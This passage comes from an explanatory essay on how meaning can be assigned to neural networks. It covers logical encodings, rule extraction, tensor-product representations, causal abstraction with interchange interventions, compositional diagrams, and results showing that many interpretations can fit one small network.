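|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0 |
| False | False | 1 |
| True | False | 3 |
| False | True | 4 |

A Hopfield network with a weight of 6 between neurons A and B, and constants of −2 for A and −3 for B, has its lowest energy when both neurons are on, which is the only state that is a model of the knowledge base. But if both neurons start off, turning on either one would raise the energy, so the network stays where it is. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore prove only that a Hopfield network encodes a knowledge base if it always reaches its lowest energy. Adding randomness to the updates can guarantee this in theory, but it isn't feasible in practice.

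Another result concerns graph networks, which process nodes joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. Each layer updates a node using its neighbours. The result covers a fragment of first-order logic that has two variables and can express counts such as "at least three nodes". For every formula in this fragment, some graph network computes it, provided each layer can also use information about the whole graph. The theorem does not show that every graph network has a matching formula.

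William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can be translated into a sentence of first-order logic with a majority quantifier if the transformer's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the text. The sentence gives the same yes-or-no answers as the transformer. The majority quantifier means "for more than half of the positions". For example, among strings of three letters, each a or b, "most letters are b" is true of abb, bab, bba and bbb.

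Even a full equivalence might not help anyone interpret a network. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that proving a translation exists doesn't necessarily tell us how to translate. Even a correct translation could be far too long to read, such as a formula that lists every input that makes a network with binary inputs output 1. A logical sentence that matches a transformer might be much shorter but still describe arithmetic instead of anything the text is about. Lillicrap and Kording's complaint about lists of weights would apply to that sentence too.

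### Getting rules out

In rule extraction, researchers start with a trained network and look for a set of rules that describes it. Suppose a neuron for D has weights of 3, 2 and 2 on inputs A, B and C and fires when the total is at least 4. Any two inputs are enough but no single one is, so the rules are "D if A and B", "D if A and C" and "D if B and C". For a neuron that needs any 10 of 20 inputs, the same procedure produces 184,756 rules. If the rule language includes "at least 10 of", one rule is enough. How readable the rules are therefore depends on the language they are written in as well as on the network.

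Extracted rules rarely match a network perfectly, so researchers measure their fidelity. In the definition d'Avila Garcez and Odense use, fidelity runs from 0 to 1 and is 1 only if the network is a neural model of the rules. Because hidden neurons have no interpretation, rules can have perfect fidelity and still misdescribe the network's steps. Rules can also go beyond the evidence, as when researchers extracted sentences about infinitely many cases from a network trained on finitely many. D'Avila Garcez and Odense see this as a potential benefit of translating networks into logic, but such sentences are also hypotheses that need testing on new inputs.

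### The right answers under the wrong reading

A network can satisfy its rules under an interpretation that nobody intended. Suppose a network reads handwritten 0s and 1s, and a fixed rule compares its readings of two pictures and answers "same" or "different". The training labels give only the correct answer for each pair. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 will be right every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The error would become obvious if someone reused the network to add digits, because it would output 2 for 0 + 0.

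Odense and d'Avila Garcez cite results showing that, in some circumstances, certain encoding methods inevitably reach high accuracy by using concepts incorrectly. In the example, labelling a single digit would rule out the swap, and so would training on sums, since only two 0s add up to 0. In a larger problem, there may be unintended readings that nobody has identified. The rule and the labels are true with or without the swap, so someone has to find it by experiment, showing the network pictures of known digits and checking how it classifies them.

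### Semantics for systems that change

Semantic encodings mainly describe the states a network settles into. Hornischer's *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation* starts instead with how a system changes. It takes three kinds of semantics from programming-language theory and finds a counterpart of each for dynamical systems, which move from one state to the next by a rule.

| Semantics | For a program | For a dynamical system |
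|---|---|---|
| Operational | The steps a machine takes to run it | The rule T that turns each state into the next |
| Denotational | The function it computes, with finite approximations | The limit of increasingly detailed finite observations |
| Logical | "If the input is 1, the output will be even" | "If we observe φ now, we will observe ψ next" |

Ideally the three agree. For example, two programs should have the same denotation exactly when the machines running them behave the same way. Hornischer reports a similar correspondence for dynamical systems.

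His logic also works for the network that runs the three-line program. In Hoare's notation, with the braces now around the conditions:

{any state} T {A fires}

{A fires} T {h fires}

{h fires} T {C fires}

Together these prove that C fires after three updates, whatever state the network starts in. The proof refers to h, so it describes the steps, which the semantic encoding leaves out.

Hornischer's own example is the training of a network. A state consists of the current weights and the data still to come, and T is one step of training. An observation might be that the network, with its current weights, classifies a particular image correctly. This gives precise meanings to claims about how training proceeds. But people choose the observations, and the theory doesn't determine which ones would correspond to concepts inside a trained network.

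### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, propose a method that gives hidden neurons a meaning. They draw on a philosophical theory in which one reason can support several propositions to different degrees, and reasons add up much as physical forces do. To apply it, they choose a set of possible worlds, such as labelled images, and treat a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true. A neuron's reasons vector lists its activation in each world.

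The vector works like evidence that changes the probabilities of the worlds. Each world's initial probability is multiplied by e to the power of the neuron's activation there, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition is

strength = ½ × log(odds of the proposition afterwards / odds before)

where the odds are the probability that the proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false. For the two-step OR network, the worlds are the four possible inputs:

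| | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the worlds are equally likely, the odds that both inputs are 1 start at 1:3. The vector for h raises them to e:3, so h supports this proposition with a strength of ½ × log(e), or 0.5. The output neuron supports it with a strength of only 0.12, but supports "at least one input is 1" with a strength of 0.5.

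The method is compositional because a neuron's vector depends only on the vectors in the previous layer and the neuron's own weights and nonlinear function. Here the output's row is the sum of the two input rows minus the row for h. The method also allows for neurons that take part in several concepts, because one vector can support many propositions.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on LeNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They used 1,024 labelled test images as the possible worlds. Neurons supported or opposed particular digits only weakly in early layers and more strongly in later ones.

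They then changed activations in one hidden layer. For images of a given digit, they picked the 20 neurons that most strongly opposed that digit and replaced each activation a with m − 3a, where m was the neuron's average. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer on all the images. In a harder test, they chose a digit, took images of other digits, and replaced the activations of the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the chosen digit with m − 5a. For seven of the ten digits, the network then gave the chosen digit about 60% of the time.

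The harder test is better evidence for the method, because a large enough disturbance to 20 neurons might change an answer regardless of what those neurons represent. If such a disturbance led to one of the nine other digits at random, it would produce the chosen digit only 11% of the time. Hornischer and Leitgeb also report that the method's success rates improved after they trained the network to have stronger reasons.

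The philosophical theory does not itself show that activations are reasons. Its axioms determine the formula up to a constant factor, but using activations as the vector's entries is a further assumption. The evidence for this assumption comes from the interventions. Neurons in an untrained network have reasons vectors too, so random networks would be a useful control. People also supply the vocabulary. If the worlds record only images and labels, the method can't show whether a neuron responds to who wrote the digit. Hornischer and Leitgeb note that researchers could add such information to the worlds.

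### Can a network recover the parts?

Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding their vectors, but a sum can lose information about how its parts fit together. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a more general version of this problem in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, contain their parts in a particular arrangement, and that mental processes are sensitive to that arrangement.

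Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks lacked a way to arrange the parts of a thought. If a network represents a thought by activating neurons for John, love and Mary, the same neurons are active for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If it has a single neuron for each thought, that neuron has no parts that stand for John or Mary. Either way, the rest of the network can't recover who loves whom. Engineers could build a network that manipulates symbols, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the symbols would then explain its thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

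Paul Smolensky's reply, set out in full in 1990, was to combine each part with its role using a tensor product. Suppose the activations for John are (1, 2) and those for Mary are (3, 1), while the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To make John the lover, we multiply each of John's numbers by each of the lover role's numbers, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2. Making Mary the loved one in the same way gives 3, −3, 1, −1. We then add the two lists.

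| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two thoughts now have different activations, and we can recover their parts with simple arithmetic. To find the lover, we average neurons 1 and 2, then neurons 3 and 4. The first row gives (1, 2), which is John, and the second gives (3, 1), which is Mary. A layer of neurons can calculate these averages, although no single neuron stands for either person. The main drawback is the number of neurons required. With 100 numbers for each part and 10 for each role, a network needs 1,000 neurons, and each level of nesting multiplies this by 10.

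Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts are not really there. They argued that one can calculate the parts from the total, but only the total is active, so only the total can cause anything. Later experiments make this less convincing. For example, Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answer by swapping "spider" for "ant", so a component of a sum can affect what a network does next. Their experiment did not test whether Claude combines parts with roles as Smolensky proposed. Smolensky's construction proves that a network can represent structure in a recoverable form, but not that training produces such a network.

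Most attempts to encode logic in networks associate states with interpretations, though d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention Smolensky's method as an exception. Semantic encodings of this kind avoid Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection without answering it. A state can make "A or B" true without having parts that match the sentence's parts, such as one that stands for A. Although a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts, the meaning of a network's state may not.

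## Can a formal mapping to a simpler model serve as the semantics?

Unlike the semantic encodings of d'Avila Garcez and Odense, causal abstraction gives hidden neurons meaning. It does this by matching groups of neurons with the variables of a simpler model that people already understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it in *Causal Abstraction* as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability. They ask when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies what happens inside a network.

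### Aligning two models

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. A network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a fixed value and recompute the variables that depend on it.

An alignment connects a network to a simpler, high-level model. It has two parts:

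- a sorting of the neurons into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, with a leftover group that the high-level model ignores;
- a translation for each group, which turns its activations into a value of the high-level variable.

The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a translation,

translate(result of intervening on the network) = result of the translated intervention on the high-level model

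The earlier proof about adding numerals has the same form, with denotation as the translation. Program analysts use a special case of causal abstraction called abstract interpretation. For example, they might track only the sign of each number in a program, which is enough to show that a product of two negative numbers is positive.

An alignment is therefore a semantics in the sense used so far, since it assigns meanings to parts of a network by rule. But those meanings depend on the alignment. For example, the neuron that computes OR if 1 means true has one exact alignment with OR and another with AND.

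### The sum of three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we suspect that it adds x and y first. Our high-level model has an intermediate variable P = x + y and an output S = P + z.

We can test this with an interchange intervention, which runs a model on one input (the base) but sets a variable to the value it has on another input (the source). If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), then in the simpler model P becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and S becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, we use activation patching to copy the activations aligned with P from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output is also 12.

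Here are two networks that each have two hidden neurons, a and b, and output a + b:

- In network A, a = x + y and b = z.
- In network B, a = x and b = y + z.

Both add correctly. If we align P with neuron a in each network and copy a from source to base, we get these outputs:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
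| 2, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the network's output matches the prediction. It is 100% for network A and 25% for network B, which matches only when y is the same in the base and the source. The score depends on which pairs of inputs we choose. With random digits, y would be the same one time in ten, so B would score about 10%. If the base and the source were always the same input, both networks would score 100%, because copying would change nothing.

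### Variables spread over several neurons

The variable we want may be spread across several neurons. Suppose a third network has the neurons u = 2x + 2y + z and v = x + y + 2z, and outputs (u + v) / 3, which is again x + y + z. In the first case in the table, copying u gives 11 and copying v gives 10, instead of 12. But P equals (2u − v) / 3 and z equals (2v − u) / 3. If we take P = 9 from the source and z = 3 from the base, and convert them back into u = 21 and v = 15, the output is 12. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

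Nobody knows the right conversion for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search learns one as a rotation of the activations. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task in which a network receives two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They first built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and confirmed that the network and the algorithm responded alike to interchange interventions. They then trained a network on the task. They could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm, but a learned rotation revealed variables that matched the algorithm.

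Such a search needs limits because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted alignment can map almost any algorithm onto any network. Geiger and colleagues treat each way of dividing a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. They prefer not to make the common assumption that features are directions in activation space.

### A plausible algorithm that fails

Another of their examples shows how strict the definition is. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x and y, with three neurons:

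- max(0, x − y)
- max(0, y − x)
- x + y

Its output is half their total. For 5 and 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5.

Geiger and colleagues simplify this network to an algorithm that checks whether x is at least as large as y, then outputs x if so and y otherwise. They ignore the third neuron, merge the other two and reduce their activations to a yes or no. The algorithm always gives the same output as the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. Let the base be (3, 5) and the source (5, 3). The algorithm takes "yes" from the source and outputs 3. The network takes the two merged neurons' activations, 2 and 0, from the source and outputs (2 + 0 + 8) / 2 = 5.

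The two neurons together encode the size of the gap between the numbers. A high-level model that adds this gap to the sum and halves the result passes the test. So the simplification that Geiger and colleagues offer is not an abstraction of the network by their own definition, even though its outputs match the network's.

### Approximate matches

Few algorithms will match a large network exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. Suppose a high-level model rounds numbers down to the nearest ten before adding them. For 17 and 25, it gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so its average error is 4.5. Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. Researchers must decide for themselves how to measure error and which interventions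 to include.

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in a language model, they performed something close to an interchange intervention. Their high-level model had one intermediate variable, such as the animal, which determined the answer. Their success rates with Claude models, 54% to 70%, resemble interchange accuracies, but even 70% has more than one possible explanation. Claude might use the two-step algorithm on only some questions, or it might always use it but represent the animal partly outside the directions the researchers swapped.

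Causal abstraction defines what it would mean for the two-step algorithm to be correct. People still have to propose the algorithm and the alignment, and only measurement can show whether they fit the network. With three possible shapes, the shape task has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, so a computer can try every pair, but researchers who study a language model have to rely on a sample.

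### Diagrams as syntax

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that causal abstraction requires researchers to have an algorithm in mind already. They want to find a network's natural parts first and then interpret them. They state their theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine, but boxes and wires are enough to explain its main ideas.

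To represent the sum of three numbers, we can draw a box f that receives x and y, and a box g that receives z and the output of f. The diagram is the syntax, which shows how the parts are connected but not what they do. The semantics consists of the functions that fill the boxes, and in this example both functions are addition. Once we fill every box, the wiring determines the function of the whole diagram.

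We can then explain a box in two ways. We can label it according to its place in the diagram, for example "f adds the first two numbers", or we can examine the function inside it and describe what that function does. Gauderis and colleagues require the two explanations to agree:

explanation of a part of the diagram = explanation of the function that fills it

If f multiplied its inputs, the diagram would look the same but the label would be wrong. If we looked only at overall behaviour, we would give networks A and B the same explanation, "adds three numbers", and miss the difference in their steps.

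*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) applies a similar idea to small models whose diagrams come from the grammar of a story, such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." Each word has its own component, and training determines what the component does. Duneau trained neural-network and quantum-circuit versions to answer questions about the stories, and explained one trained model's behaviour by examining its components and how they interact. An ordinary network has no grammar to supply the diagram, so researchers have to look for a suitable diagram themselves.

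### The shortest faithful explanation

A network usually has many valid diagrams. We could even draw it as a single box and label it "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues choose between explanations by counting the bits needed to communicate the network's function:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The length of the explanation measures its complexity, and the length of the corrections measures how unfaithful it is. For example, a table of one-bit outputs for every combination of ten binary variables takes 1,024 bits. Suppose a 50-bit rule is wrong for three combinations. Each takes 10 bits to identify, so the corrections add 30 bits and the total is 80.

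Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on unfaithfulness and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than simply minimising the total. They also apply the limit to every box that the explanation covers. Someone who knows the explanation must be able to reconstruct approximately what each box does, which rules out labels like "a mathematical function".

It is hard to measure how long an explanation has to be for a human listener. Gauderis and colleagues therefore prove an upper limit:

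length of the explanation ≤ wiring + functions in the boxes + cost of interpreting those functions

A computer can calculate the wiring and function terms from the network alone, whereas the cost of interpretation depends on the person.

Compressive refinement means redrawing the diagram so that its wiring and functions take fewer bits to describe, while the whole network still computes the same function, exactly or within a set tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and identifies an animal and a colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

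| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| A shared box that feeds an animal box and a colour box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, without the link from the shared box to the colour box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The colour box's output doesn't depend on the link, so removing the link leaves the function unchanged. The new diagram is shorter and clearly shows that the classifier works out the animal and the colour separately.

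Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits per item matters less than which diagram is shorter, but that number can change which one is shorter. If each box or wire took more than about 75 bits instead of 16, the single box would have the shortest description of the three.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The upper limit on the explanation's length is proven, but lowering it doesn't guarantee a shorter explanation. Gauderis and colleagues also show that refinement lowers the limit only if it saves more bits in the diagram than it adds to the interpretation. This always holds if their way of counting bits already gives shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret.

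That condition holds if the patterns that make a network compressible are also the ones people find meaningful, which is close to the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The theorems hold without this principle, as Gauderis and colleagues stress, but their usefulness depends on it. To test the principle, researchers would have to give people different diagrams of the same network and see which ones they understand.

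Gauderis and colleagues also cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of small functions. The theorem makes it more plausible that a compact diagram exists, but such a diagram might not match the network's own steps, and people may be unable to find it.

The paper reports no experiments on real networks. It does show that several methods already in use on language models are forms of refinement, and what each one can miss:

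- A transcoder replaces one layer with a wider layer in which few neurons are active at a time. Since it treats each layer separately, it can't find patterns that span several layers.
- An attribution graph has to match only the behaviour of the network as a whole, so its parts may not correspond to parts of the original network.
- A weight-sparse transformer, which has few connections from the start, may be easier to understand, but it is a new network and does not explain an existing one.

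### When are two interpretations the same?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two networks work the same way without first finding out how either works. A researcher could then study a small network and apply the results to a large one.

They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A network implements an interpretation if the interpretation is an abstraction of the circuit the network uses for the task, in roughly Geiger and colleagues' sense. They compare whole families of networks because other researchers had shown that one circuit can have several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits.

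Nobody can list every network in such a family, so Sun and Toneva sample from it. They alter parts of a network that lie outside its circuit for the task, which should not affect the interpretation. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each answer should be equally common. With n comparisons starting from each network, and s cases in which the network's own variant is more similar, the score is

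congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If n is 10, there are 20 comparisons. The congruity is 1 if the network's own variant is more similar in 10 of them, 0.7 if it is more similar in 13, and 0 if it is more similar in all 20.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They devised six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. For each algorithm, they hard-coded a transformer and generated 100 variants. Congruity was high between networks that used the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms.

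Sun and Toneva then tested language models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of various sizes use another. Using 200 sentences and 10 variants of each model, Sun and Toneva found that congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model does the task the same way as the 160-million-weight one, so studying the small model would be enough. They could not explain why two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores.

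The scores are consistent with the earlier circuit research, but GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different text, which could make their activations differ even if they followed the same steps. Scores on a task where both families use the same circuit would help to separate these explanations.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two interpretations can be. In outline,

distance between interpretations ≤ spread of each + difference in activations + errors

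The spread of an interpretation is how much the networks that implement it can differ from one another. A vague interpretation such as "gives the right answer" fits very different networks, so its spread is large and the limit is not very informative. A lower limit has also been proved, so if small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in activations, a large enough difference in activations implies different interpretations.

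The errors are small only if each layer's activations and the network's output are each nearly a linear function of the other. This seems doubtful for a layer that represents a spider when the answer is 8. Researchers also have to find each network's circuit, normally by experiment, before they know which parts they can safely alter.

### What it takes to generalise

An interpretation can pass every test on one set of inputs and fail on another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this often happens because researchers make causal claims that their evidence does not support. They use a ladder of three kinds of claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

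| Kind of claim | Example about a model that refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Association | These activations predict whether the model will refuse. |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often it refuses the tested prompts. |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, different activations would have made it refuse. |

Probing alone can't show what a network uses, because information can be present in a network without being used. Even a patching experiment shows only that changing a component is enough to change the output, not that the component is necessary or is the only mechanism involved.

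Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence warranted. They judged this mainly from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely. They recognise that the result is better evidence of unclear wording than of mistaken findings.

Evidence of the right kind can still fit several answers. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if every text about films in a dataset is positive and every one about politics is negative, no method can separate a model's representation of topic from its representation of sentiment using those texts alone. With suitably varied pairs of texts, one kind of autoencoder provably recovers the separate concepts, though not their order or scale.

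Joshi and colleagues use this point against the pragmatic approach of Google DeepMind's team. They argue that success on a practical test supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. The team's classifiers built from sparse autoencoders had done worse than hoped on unfamiliar data, and Joshi and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to training data that did not determine which features would carry over. This diagnosis is plausible, and researchers can use it to decide which assumptions to check. But they still have to find out whether those assumptions hold for the new data, and by then they may be able to run the practical test on that data too.

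Joshi and colleagues also regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for individual activations, because researchers can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas doctors can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what Claude would have answered if it had not represented a spider, researchers need to know which change to its activations removes the spider and nothing else. An alignment would specify that change, but it is also a hypothesis that they would have to test with interchange interventions.

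## What makes one assignment of meaning the right one?

Researchers can refute an alignment with an interchange intervention, but several alignments may pass every test they could run. Philosophers debating whether the mind is a computer have faced a version of this problem. If we may freely choose how to translate a system's states into those of a computation, almost any system implements almost any computation.

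### Rocks, walls and networks

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock can be interpreted as running a program. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B, over four seconds. In that time a rock's atoms move, so it passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly joked that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

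D'Avila Garcez and Odense find the same problem in their own theory. The network that runs their three-line program always settles into one state. An encoding function could map that state to the models of any consistent set of sentences, such as the rules of chess, which would make the network a semantic encoding of chess.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense describe several replies to Searle, each of which restricts the translation. A reply might require that the system's states carry information about the outside world, that the system's parts relate to one another as the parts of the computation do, or that the computation benefits the organism. They are most interested in the last requirement. They suggest that the encodings worth having in a network are those that affect how well it learns its data, but they say nobody has yet stated general conditions for this.

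Another reply is that a program also determines what would have happened from a different starting state, while Putnam's translation covers only the four seconds that actually passed. Causal abstraction applies the same standard, since an alignment has to correctly predict what happens when researchers change the network's activations.

### When the translation does the computing

That requirement is still too weak. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment between algorithm and network can be chosen freely, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that performs the task.

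The neuron that computes OR shows how this can happen. It adds its two inputs and fires if the total is at least 1. Suppose someone claims that it follows a different algorithm, which first checks whether the inputs differ and then outputs 1 if they do or if input 1 is 1. This also computes OR. The claim comes with a translation:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Do the inputs differ? | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
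| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 |

Let the base be (0, 0) and the source (1, 0). We take "yes" from the source and keep the 0 for input 1 from the base. The table translates "yes, 0" back into the inputs (0, 1), and the neuron outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. All 16 pairs of base and source pass the test. But the table, not the neuron, computes whether the inputs differ. No rotation of the two inputs would pass, so the kind of alignment that Geiger and colleagues use would have shown that the claim is false.

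The general theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already gives the right outputs.

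These are enough, roughly, because activations are real numbers, so a layer has far more possible patterns of activation than there are inputs. For each combination of source and base, an unrestricted alignment can use a pattern that no input produces and that happens to lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such alignments can be learned in practice, again using the task of determining whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. With rotations, the variables for whether each pair matches were easy to find in the first layer of a small trained network and much harder to find in the third. With nonlinear alignments this difference vanished, so a researcher would have reached a different conclusion about where the network compares the items. The most flexible alignments also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on an untrained network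 with random weights.

The result was starker for language models, which had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one variable for the order in which the names recur. Nonlinear alignments matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently flexible alignment was nearly perfect at every stage of training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

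Some alignments were hard to learn, however. For an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% even with nonlinear alignments. When Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million examples it fitted no more than 55%. This method may fail to find an alignment that exists. The alignments for language models also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

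Testing alignments on unfamiliar kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard. Testing on new examples of a familiar kind is not enough, because the alignments for random networks passed that test.

Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear alignments. This is a reasonable bet for large language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable represented nonlinearly in one, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. But in *Parasite Features* (2026), rotations missed meaningful representations in harder tasks, while more flexible linear alignments sometimes linked unrelated features in a way that imitated the variable researchers were looking for. For example, one alignment made it seem that the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was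 singular or plural.

### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of a single network pass the field's usual tests. They chose a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether the rest still computed XOR perfectly, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 on average and 45,543 in total. They then did the reverse, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every interchange intervention. They found perfect alignments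 for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Méloux and colleagues did not count swaps of 0 and 1 as separate readings, so these counts leave out the ambiguity of a neuron that computes OR or AND depending on whether 1 means true. A neuron's gate can also depend on which activations we count as true. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as true, and AND if we count only 2 as true.

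Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

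It's unclear what follows for models that are larger but also learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained one larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

### Which explanations conflict?

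Some of these explanations may be compatible. A forecast in Celsius and the same forecast in Fahrenheit look different, but a fixed rule converts each into the other, and both describe the same weather. Similarly, we can call two readings of a network compatible if a fixed translation turns each into the other and they then make the same predictions about every intervention. The OR and AND readings of a neuron meet this standard when we swap true and false everywhere.

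Harmless differences also arise when we redescribe the network itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an exact abstraction survives any one-to-one translation of the network's states, and that exact agreement between two models does not determine where in the network each variable is. Two researchers could therefore agree on the algorithm and still disagree about which neurons carry it out.

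Méloux and colleagues count any difference in location as a conflict. This seems too strict, because a network with a spare copy of a component really has it in two places. Their circuit test also runs each circuit by itself, which shows that the circuit could perform the task but not that it does so in the intact network. They recommend a stricter test that would require researchers to justify leaving out the other parts. So it is unknown how many of the 45,702 explanations really conflict, and the number could be much smaller.

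They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists can normally convert one formulation into the other, so the difference looks more like one between two temperature scales than a conflict.

When two interpretations of a network really conflict, some experiment can usually tell them apart. If one researcher says that a network adds x and y first, and another says that it adds y and z first, they will predict different results when someone copies an activation from one run to another. The hard cases are conflicting interpretations that no experiment can separate.

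### Rabbits and wrong sums

W. V. O. Quine thought such cases were everywhere in language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to work out which phrase in the speaker's language means "the same as". If the phrase the linguist picks actually means "belongs to the same animal as", "undetached rabbit part" still fits every answer.

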